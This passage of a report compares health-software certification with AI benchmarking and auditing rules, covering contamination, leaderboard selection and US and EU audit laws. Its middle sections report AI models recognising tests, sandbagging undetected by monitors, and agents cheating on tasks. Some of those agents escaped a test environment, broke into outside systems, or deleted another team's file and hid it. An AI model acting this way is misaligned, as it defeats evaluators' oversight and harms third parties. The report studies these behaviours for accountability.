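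The paper proposes an "Anti-Hack score", which counts every leaked question as wrong. Suppose 30% of a benchmark has leaked, and a model correctly answers all of the leaked questions and 60% of the rest. Its published score is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72%, and its Anti-Hack score is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. If the leaked questions are as hard as the others, its real ability is 60%, so the published score is too high and the Anti-Hack score is too low. On HumanEval, ERNIE's Anti-Hack score could not exceed 4% however well the model programs. The score therefore measures only the ability a developer has demonstrated, which may be less than the model's real ability.

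Contamination may matter less for comparing models than for certifying them. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared models' scores on original and reworded questions. Contamination raised the scores, but the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997. Only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed well-supported signs that one model had gained more than others. This is reassuring for a buyer who wants the best model, but a certifier with a pass mark of 80% could still pass models that should fail, because contamination could raise every model's score from 70% to 85% without changing the ranking.

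A model that has memorised an answer may still give it when the question is reworded, in which case comparing scores on the original and reworded questions would understate how much memorisation inflated the original score.

New questions are a better check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company worried about contamination and built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this version than the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two flaws that nobody had reported before, so it can't have memorised those two.

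*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that keeping test questions secret closes only one route to an inflated score. An agent, meaning a model that can use tools and take actions, might still find the answers online during the test.

### The Llama 4 entry

Visitors to LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, type in a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its LMArena score of 1417, which put it second.

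Meta disclosed in fine print that the Llama 4 model on LMArena was an "experimental chat version" "optimized for conversationality". The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that this version was not available to customers. The version customers could get ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

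The fall from 2nd to 32nd makes the difference in quality look larger than it was, because scores on the site are often close together. Style explains part of the fall. In the more than 2,000 contests that LMArena published, the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. It dropped from 2nd to 5th when the site's adjustment for style was switched on.

A Meta spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and had now released its open version. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions. LMArena said Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and tightened the policy. The Verge reported that Meta had not explicitly broken the rules.

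Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. But LeCun also said he had barely been involved with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he may have been repeating what colleagues told him.

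This is the special test build from the EHR cases, except that Greenway and NextGen allegedly concealed what they had shown the tester, while Meta disclosed it where few people would look. The practical result for customers was similar. The independent researcher Simon Willison told The Verge, "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on."

A tested version can differ from the released one without any attempt to mislead. Safeguards in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 hand some questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in one independent index, mostly science questions, so the published score combined the work of two models. Another tester, Vals AI, published two scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. By contrast, OpenAI's hacking results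 for Astra describe the model with a level of access that ordinary customers do not have.

### The best of 27

Viztek allegedly kept retrying until a build of its software passed certification. A developer on LMArena could similarly enter many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million LMArena contests and 243 models. It found that between January and March 2025, Meta had 27 private versions on the site, all in the run-up to Llama 4, and Google had ten. Including the site's separate leaderboard for images brought Meta's total to 43.

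Luck alone can give such a developer a better score. Suppose it enters 27 equally good models. Each measured score is the true score plus a random error, because it depends on a limited number of votes. Call the standard deviation of that error σ. Any one entry has only a 2.3% chance of landing more than 2σ above its true score, but the chance that at least one of the 27 does is 1 − 0.977²⁷, a little under half. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected best of *n* entries, in units of σ, is

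E = ∫ *x* · *n* · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*,

where φ is the bell curve, Φ is the share of the curve below *x*, and the integral runs over all values of *x*. For *n* = 27 this comes to about 2.0. The best of 27 equally good entries therefore scores about two standard deviations above their average.

Singh and colleagues reported margins of about ±20 points around their own entries' scores. If those are 95% intervals, σ is about 10 points.

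| Equally good entries | Expected best score above the average | In points, if σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 22 |

A twenty-point difference can move a model several places in the ranking. The researchers entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

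LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was only noise. That is correct, but noise still inflates the published score if a developer can choose the higher of the two.

LMArena's objection to the size of the effect was stronger. In the paper's simulation, privately testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points according to the summary, but testing twenty raised it by about 50 according to the main text. LMArena objected that such figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the scores would vary. It estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. By the formula above, that corresponds to a σ of about 5, which would take roughly four times as many votes per entry as a σ of 10. For equally good entries, a gain of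 10 to 20 points seems much more likely than 100.

LMArena also argued that when versions differ, private testing helps developers find their best model, which is good for everyone. This is fair as long as the developer then releases that model. To deal with luck, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. New votes are the right remedy because a lucky error in the old votes won't carry over to them.

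Collecting new votes does not correct for a developer tuning its model to voters' tastes. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different amounts of LMArena data and raised its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that the gain is weak evidence of how people would vote, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge.

The two sides also disagree about whether the rules were fair. The researchers said only some companies seemed to know about private testing, while LMArena said any developer could test models privately and that its policy had been public since March 2024. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the site, and they disclosed this.

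### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise an emissions test, but a language model can learn from its training to tell when it is being tested, without anyone intending it. This ability is called evaluation awareness. A model that has it may not act on it, and whether it does is harder to measure than the awareness itself.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the models from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest scored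 highest.

Asking a model whether something is a test may suggest the possibility to it, so these scores show what models can do when prompted. Models also remark on being tested without being asked. Li and colleagues note that Anthropic reported an increase in such remarks in the system card, or published safety report, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share of tests in which the model made them rose from 20% to 80% during training. For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, hugobowne's *Overview* of the system card gives a figure of about 29% of the transcripts from one audit. The tests differed, so the two figures do not show a decline.

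Models probably recognise tests more often than they write that they do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in all six models studied, a simple statistical tool could separate test prompts from real ones by reading the model's internal signals. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) likewise reports that the model's internal signals largely distinguish tests from real use.

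The same card says this has had "only modest behavioral effects" so far. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals linked to recognising a test, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed too. Recognising a test could make a model behave better if it responds to being watched, or worse if it treats a simulation as having no real consequences.

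In October 2025, Anthropic did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three families of extreme scenarios, including one about blackmail, because the model's responses often identified them as tests. The company said it did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in real situations of that kind (quoted in Willison, 2025).

OpenAI published a similar result for Astra. It took some hard hacking problems and planted a forbidden way to get the answer in the surrounding test software. The older GPT-5.6 Sol usually tried to exploit it, and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that in at least half of the runs, Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. This makes its perfect record less convincing, though it does not prove that Astra would have cheated otherwise. Within a week of publication, OpenAI added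 a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging means that a model or its developer deliberately underperforms on a test. A tester who sees a low score has to work out whether the model could not do the task or did not try.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers instructed Astra to underperform and evade monitoring, the monitors that read its written reasoning failed to detect the underperformance. Because Astra was following instructions, this shows only that it can underperform undetected, not that it is inclined to. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning.

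Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 for unprompted sandbagging and found none, according to their system cards. This is mildly reassuring, but the finding is only as reliable as the monitoring. Astra's results are a reason not to rely on it heavily, though they come from another company's model and monitors.

### Agents that cheat on their tasks

A model can also make itself look more capable than it is. An agent working on a programming or security task may look up the solution, read the file that contains the answer or attack the scoring software.

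The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating as using a shortcut that the task forbids or was never meant to allow, whether or not the model intends to deceive. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked on its security tasks sometimes tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, which AISI thinks is because the details of training matter more.

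AISI had accidentally made one of its tasks impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a security test, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

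Cheating can greatly distort scores. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions and had all 1,518 attempts audited. Without a warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly, so about 37% of the passes involved cheating. With the sternest warning, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when told not to.

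Earlier audits had found far less cheating. According to Kouremetis, NIST detected it in only 0.3% of the records from one security benchmark, but warned that its review tool might miss cases. The models and tasks also differed, so the two rates are not directly comparable. AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and that they described it as wrong less than half the time.

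The security company Gray Swan launched the broadest recent comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures cheating. It gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, repeats each version of a task five times, and reports the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

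| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The cheating benchmark covers 20 models, and the seven with the lowest cheating rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, which fits AISI's view that training makes much of the difference. Small gaps near the top, such as 0.8% against 1.1%, may be chance. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so the models should not have memorised them, but a model that detects that its honesty is being tested may cheat less than it would in real use. Gray Swan has also worked with OpenAI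 to test its models' resistance to attacks. This is not evidence of bias, but an auditor should disclose such a relationship.

### When failing is profitable

Unlike an EHR vendor, which always wanted its product to look capable, an AI developer may want its model to look incapable when the model is tested for dangerous abilities, such as helping to build a biological weapon.

Astra reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's own safety rules call Critical. OpenAI then had to add stricter isolation, encryption and monitoring, and it paused internal work that did not yet comply. A lower score would have spared it much of that work and delay. OpenAI reported the high score anyway, so developers do not always act on that incentive. They also have a reason to advertise strong models, including to customers who want help defending their systems.

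This reversal undermines the best defence against hard-coding, which is to ask new questions, because a model that is holding back can fail a new question as easily as an old one. One genuine success proves that a model can do a dangerous task, but the model may fail 300 times just because it refused, did not try or had poor tools.

A developer could also get a low score for its model without lying, by putting little effort into the test. *Benchmark Contamination* warns that even when no questions have leaked, a score can be impossible to interpret if nobody reports the tools and effort used to get it.

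Vals AI found that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all of its questions on biology and cybersecurity. The usual scoring would make such a model seem to know almost nothing about either subject. OpenAI deals with this by counting refusals as successes in some of its tests for dangerous abilities, which gives a cautious upper limit. *GPT-6 Astra*, a LessWrong commentary on the system card, suggests that a few of Astra's large gains may be artefacts of this adjustment. If so, the method overstated the danger, which is usually safer than understating it.

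### Where the comparison is weak

The EHR rules specified what a product had to do, and anyone with the RxNorm database could check whether a prescription carried the right code. Nobody has written an equally complete list of what a capable or safe AI model must do. Benchmarks test loosely defined abilities such as "reasoning" or "being helpful", so it is often hard to tell whether a model that passes has the ability. For example, the friendly style of Meta's experimental Maverick may have been a trick to win votes or a quality the voters wanted.

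AI models and their tests also change faster than health record software. NextGen's certificate named version 5.8.0.77 of its software, so it was possible in principle to check whether customers had that version. OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September 2026 and made six entries in its change log by the end of the month. The entries corrected a faulty medical test, noted updates to some of the alignment tests, and added two more models and a new product. OpenAI also says that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. Correcting errors quickly is good, but such frequent changes leave very little fixed for a certificate to cover.

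The biggest difference is who does the gaming. At Viztek, employees allegedly decided to deceive the tester. When an AI agent looks up an answer, its developer may not have wanted that or known about it, and may itself be misled by the score. The False Claims Act punishes false claims that a company makes knowingly, so a model's unintended cheating is not in itself fraud by its developer.

That defence gets weaker once the company learns that its model cheated. If a developer's own audit showed that a third of its model's passes involved cheating, and the developer still used the full score to sell the model to a federal agency, its position would look much more like that of eClinicalWorks, whose employees allegedly knew about the missing codes.

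## What would AI certificates and audits check, and who would do the checking?

None of the three American state laws on the most advanced AI requires anyone to certify what a model can do. The strictest, in Illinois, will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, mainly to check whether they have followed their own safety procedures. In the European Union, by contrast, officials can test a general-purpose model themselves. Under most of the other schemes, the company chooses and pays its examiner, as EHR vendors did.

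### Auditing a procedure and certifying a capability

Suppose a developer promises in writing to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to add safeguards if the model scores above 70%. An auditor of procedures checks whether the developer ran the test, recorded the score and did what it promised, while a certifier of capabilities runs a test and states what the model can do. If the model scored 60% only because it detected the test and underperformed, the developer has still kept its promise, and the auditor can truthfully report full compliance even though the model is dangerous.

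TÜV Rheinland was in roughly this position when it checked the breast implant maker's procedures but not the implants.

But an audit of procedures can find things that a capability test can't. An auditor entitled to see NextGen's internal records might have found the message about "faking the certification." Procedures also tend to outlast models, so an audit report may still be useful after the developer replaces its model.

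The bigger weakness is that the developer usually writes the procedures it is audited against. A company with a modest safety plan can get a clean report more easily than one that promises more. A customer who hears that a developer passed its audit may well think that somebody has found its models safe.

### California and New York: publish and report

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, has been in force since January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

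Each of these developers must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping to create a biological weapon, will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new model and report any critical safety incident to the state within 15 days.

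New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) uses much of California's wording but shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to run the scheme. The office may add its own reporting requirements.

Neither law requires an outside review. A developer must describe its approach to using third parties to assess its models and disclose how much they were involved in assessing each one. It could apparently comply by disclosing that no third party was involved. Like ONC's model card rule for clinical AI, these laws require disclosure but set no minimum standard.

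Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the first version of New York's RAISE Act required an annual independent audit and banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law dropped both provisions. California's working group on AI policy had also recommended third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

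Publication is still useful. Both legislatures noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that the information was too inconsistent across companies. The laws also make these promises enforceable, since the state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about it. But someone has to notice the violation first, and the EHR cases suggest that this is the hard part of enforcement.

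### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the annual audit as the Illinois law's most significant departure from the other two laws. The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first becomes large enough, whichever is later.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the section of the act on safety frameworks. That section covers writing the framework, following it, publishing information about new models and sending the state regular summaries of the risks from models in internal use. The auditor's report must:

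- state whether the developer has "substantially complied"
- explain any material departures and recommend improvements
- assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
- describe the audit's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

The lead auditor signs it. The duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours is in a different section, so the auditor does not directly check whether the company met that deadline.

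The audit is mostly about procedures, but the same section also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer has told the public that its model cannot help anyone build a weapon, a conscientious auditor might want to test that claim. The act leaves it unclear how far the auditor should go. It requires access to all "materials" reasonably necessary for the audit but does not specifically mention the models. Otherwise, it refers to generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, which barely exist yet for AI.

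Illinois defines independence narrowly. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. If it dislikes one year's report, it can hire a different firm the next year, and every audit firm will know this. Even Gujarat's old system made an audit firm stop auditing a plant after three years, but Illinois has no such limit.

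The developer also controls much of what others learn. It can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and forbid notes or copies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish a summary and a copy, but it can redact trade secrets and anything that might endanger security. The state can see the report on request, but that copy can be redacted too. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. But the developer makes the initial decision about what to redact, and it could be tempted to interpret "trade secrets" broadly.

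Penalties are low for companies of this size. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York has the same limits, and California's is $1 million per violation. A developer that gained more than $1 million from a first false statement would still profit if caught, unless it also faced other claims. The act exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. It sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report, though other laws might apply.

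Illinois protects employees who report violations and requires large developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel. Unlike the federal False Claims Act, it does not offer those employees a share of the penalty. That act would cover an AI developer only if its false statements led to false claims for federal money.

Even so, the Illinois audit would probably catch some failures that California and New York would miss. A developer that skipped a promised test, or changed its safety threshold after seeing the score, would have to hide that from an outsider entitled to see the relevant records. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law, according to *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026). They may think audits are valuable, or they may not expect this one to be burdensome.

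### Europe: self-assessment for most, inspection for a few

The EU's AI Act is closer to ordinary product certification. It classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and identifying people from their faces. It also covers AI that is a safety component in products such as lifts, or that is itself a medical device needing outside approval.

For most of the listed uses, the company that makes the system also assesses it. The company checks its own quality controls and technical documents against the Act, signs a declaration that the system conforms, and puts the CE mark on it. In EHR certification, this is called attestation.

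Outside assessment applies in two situations. The maker of a biometric system must use a notified body, a private organisation that a national government has authorised, unless the maker has fully applied the official European standards. AI in a regulated product follows the existing rules for that product, which often also require a notified body. The maker chooses and pays the notified body.

Notified bodies assessing biometric systems have stronger powers than TÜV Rheinland claimed it had over implants. They review the maker's quality system and technical documents, can examine the training and test data, and must run their own tests if the maker's do not satisfy them. They also carry out periodic audits, and a substantial change to a biometric system requires a new assessment.

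The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postpone the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

In a 2021 joint opinion, the EU's data protection authorities objected to self-assessment and argued that outside assessment should be the general rule for high-risk AI. Lawmakers limited outside assessment, at least at first, partly because existing certifiers had more experience with product safety than with AI. That concern was reasonable, but the limit leaves most high-risk systems with no independent check before sale. Certifiers also will not gain much experience with AI if few companies have to use them.

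General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under separate rules. Developers of the most capable ones must evaluate their own models and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice also calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a developer searches for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate these models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this if a developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a serious risk. It can demand access to the model through an API or other means, including the source code. Refusing access or supplying misleading information can cost a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times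 the Illinois maximum for a first violation.

This is the only regime here in which the developer neither picks nor pays the examiner. The examiner can also test the released model at any time, with questions the developer has not seen. Its weakness is that the Commission does not have to use this power. A developer cannot predict an inspection, but it may reasonably expect that most of its models will never be inspected.

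### California's auditors

California has not followed Illinois in requiring an audit. In September 2026 it passed two laws about the auditors.

The final text of SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to set up, by January 2028, a process for designating "independent verification organizations", which would be auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI models and systems. The agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, methods and independence. A designated organisation may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment terms may not depend on the result.

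Nobody has to hire one of these organisations, and the state does not endorse the models they assess. Each organisation must report yearly on its methods and funding, but the law does not require it to publish its findings about any model. If somebody sues over harm that a model caused, an audit that met the recognised standards counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

Earlier versions of the bill were much closer to certification. In one, the organisations would "certify qualified AI models or AI applications," according to a legislative analysis. By June 2026, the bill called for a state commission to write "advanced safety standards" for systems that did substantially more than the law required, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The final law has neither the commission nor the standards. Technology trade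 associations had opposed the bill, and AI safety groups had supported it.

The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the internal controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. They may not audit their own work, and their reports must disclose any important evidence or access they did not get. This disclosure helps readers tell a thorough audit from one in which the company gave the auditor little access. However, the report goes to the company, and the law does not require the company to publish it.

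The rules on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit were weakened. An earlier version barred an auditor from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars individuals from seeking or negotiating one while they work on the audit, but lets them do so the day after it ends.

Auditors who break the rules can lose their registration after a chance to correct the violation, and the agency can refer them to the attorney general. The public can report misconduct to the agency. California therefore starts with more control over auditors than ONC at first had over its testing laboratories.

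Supporters see the two laws as preparation. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* described the register as a way to identify reliable auditors in case the law later requires audits. The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, backed the bills as complementary. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit." Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, argued in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California had to act because the federal government would not.

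The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature". According to Citizen Portal, its witness told legislators that AI auditing lacks objective standards and that a register would therefore encourage audits of doubtful quality. The objection has some merit, because a registration number in an advertisement may look like a mark of quality even though the state disclaims any endorsement. But standards are unlikely to develop without audits, and the law requires auditors to disclose which standards they use.

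### Proposals for testing the models

Some developers now want stricter rules than the states have passed. In 2024 Anthropic expected the law to require third-party testing eventually but thought it was not yet obvious what the standards should be. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for mandatory tests by a qualified third party, in an essay that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. He compared the scheme to aircraft regulation and wanted it to include the power to block or reverse a model's release.

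Anthropic's accompanying proposal gives the evaluator a more modest role. The developer would hire an evaluator with no financial interest in the company and give it access to the company's most capable models and full risk report. The evaluator would publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the company's main claims and whether the redactions in the public version of the report were appropriate. It could also publish concerns about the company's behavior during the review. In Illinois, by contrast, the developer redacts and publishes the auditor's report. The developer would still choose the evaluator under Anthropic's proposal, though, and a large company can afford such a review more easily than a small rival.

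The comparison with aircraft also has limits. Regulators have a long list of things a safe aircraft must do, but nobody has a comparable list for AI models. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, whereas an aircraft behaves the same with an inspector on board.

AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, proposes what a thorough audit would involve in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Auditors would examine the whole organisation as well as its models, have deep access to confidential information, and continue checking after their first report. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from an audit of limited duration to continuous verification designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

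Readers could use the levels to judge how much confidence an audit deserves, which EHR certificates did not let them do. But higher levels require more access and money, and a company that volunteers for an audit can choose a low one. The paper also discusses the risks of letting the audited company pay for its audit, and some alternatives.

### Private certificates

Companies can already pay to be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023 that covers how an organisation manages AI. An accredited certification body checks that the company has policies, assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects problems, then normally returns each year to check again. The standard suits almost any organisation, including a bank that only uses other companies' models, so it sets no level of performance for any model. A company could comply fully even if its models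 perform poorly.

AIUC-1 is a narrower standard for AI agents that businesses deploy. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance, launched it in 2025. It combines a review of the applicant's safeguards with technical tests designed to make the agent misbehave, which are repeated at least every quarter. Insurance adds an incentive for careful testing that EHR certification lacked, because an insurer that covers a badly tested agent may have to pay for its mistakes. But insurers care about losses they cover, and harm to people who never make a claim may cost them nothing. A start-up that wants its standard to spread also has a reason not to fail too many applicants.

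In 2023, a group that included Halamka and the then head of ONC proposed a national network of assurance laboratories for health care AI. A laboratory would test a clinical model, such as a sepsis alert, on patient records that its developer had not used. Hard-coding would not help a developer pass such a test. Critics, including Republican members of Congress, worried that big hospital systems and technology companies would end up judging their competitors. A laboratory's result might also be a poor guide to how the model would perform at a particular hospital, as the Leapfrog scores suggest.

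### The schemes compared

| Scheme | What the examiner looks at | Who chooses and pays | Secret tests? | After release | Penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHR certification, for comparison | One build of a product | Vendor | No, mostly published scripts | Surveillance, mostly after complaints | Up to triple damages if it led to false federal claims |
| Illinois SB 315 | Company's procedures | Developer | Tests not required | Yearly audit; incident reports in 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
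| New York RAISE Act | No outside examiner required | – | – | Incident reports in 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 53 | No outside examiner required | – | – | Incident reports in 15 days | Up to $1 million |
| California SB 813 | Risks of a model or system | Assessed company, if it wants an assessment | Up to the auditor | No repeat required | Auditor may lose its designation |
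| California AB 1405 | Company's internal controls | Audited company | Up to the auditor | No repeat required | Auditor may lose its registration |
| EU, high-risk systems | System and its maker's quality controls | Usually the maker checks itself; otherwise it hires a notified body | Not required | Monitoring by the maker; reassessment after big changes | Up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover |
| EU, general-purpose models | Model | Commission | Possible | Commission can test at any time | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
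| Anthropic's proposal | Model and the company's risk report | Developer | Up to the evaluator | Regular reviews | Depends on the law adopted |
| AVERI's proposal | Whole company and its models | Open; the paper discusses alternatives to company payment | Depends on the audit | Continuous at the highest level | None of its own |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Company's procedures | Company | No model tests | Yearly checks | Loss of certificate |
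| AIUC-1 | Deployed agent and its safeguards | Company | Partly | Tests at least every quarter | Loss of certificate |
| Health AI laboratories | One clinical model | Developer or hospital | Yes, on unseen patient data | Some monitoring proposed | None of their own |

The EU's percentages apply if they come to more than the fixed sums, except for small companies in the high-risk scheme.

### A profession that barely exists

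Every scheme that relies on outside examiners needs people who understand frontier models and do not work for the companies that build them. Malackowski and Malackowski complain that Illinois has ordered an audit from "a profession that does not exist." The Illinois act requires auditors to have experience of employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety, and many of those experts work for developers or used to. A strict ban on past connections would exclude much of the available talent, but a loose one would let people audit their friends. California compromises by barring people from an audit for a year after they leave a job at the company in which they had material responsibility for the matters under audit.

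The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported AB 1405, compared AI audits to financial ones and told legislators that business would not work without audited accounts. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, so the comparison shows that audits can be useful under that arrangement. But financial auditors follow detailed accounting rules and can check a company's figures against its bank statements. AI auditors have few such rules and often no outside record against which to check what the developer tells them.

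Examiners also need computing power, and the developer may be the only one able to supply it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The investigation used about $400,000 of API credits, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. OpenAI provided the credits free, and the investigators used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. Illinois forbids auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, but its act does not make clear whether free credits on that scale would count.

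## Which features would make an AI certificate harder to game?

An AI certificate would be harder to game if the examiner drew secret questions at random, checked that customers get the model it tested, and did not depend on the developer for work or pay. Each feature blocks a different trick, so a certificate with only one of them would still be easy to beat. Solid arithmetic supports random draws, and a good experiment supports independent pay, but that experiment was in factories. Most of the other safeguards are sensible, but nobody has tested them properly on AI.

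The question is now urgent because SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed with the White House in December 2026 to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A month earlier, Desai (2026) asked in *Schellman CEO* who would audit the auditors. That is a fair question, although Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and has an interest in the answer.

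### The proposal in JAMA

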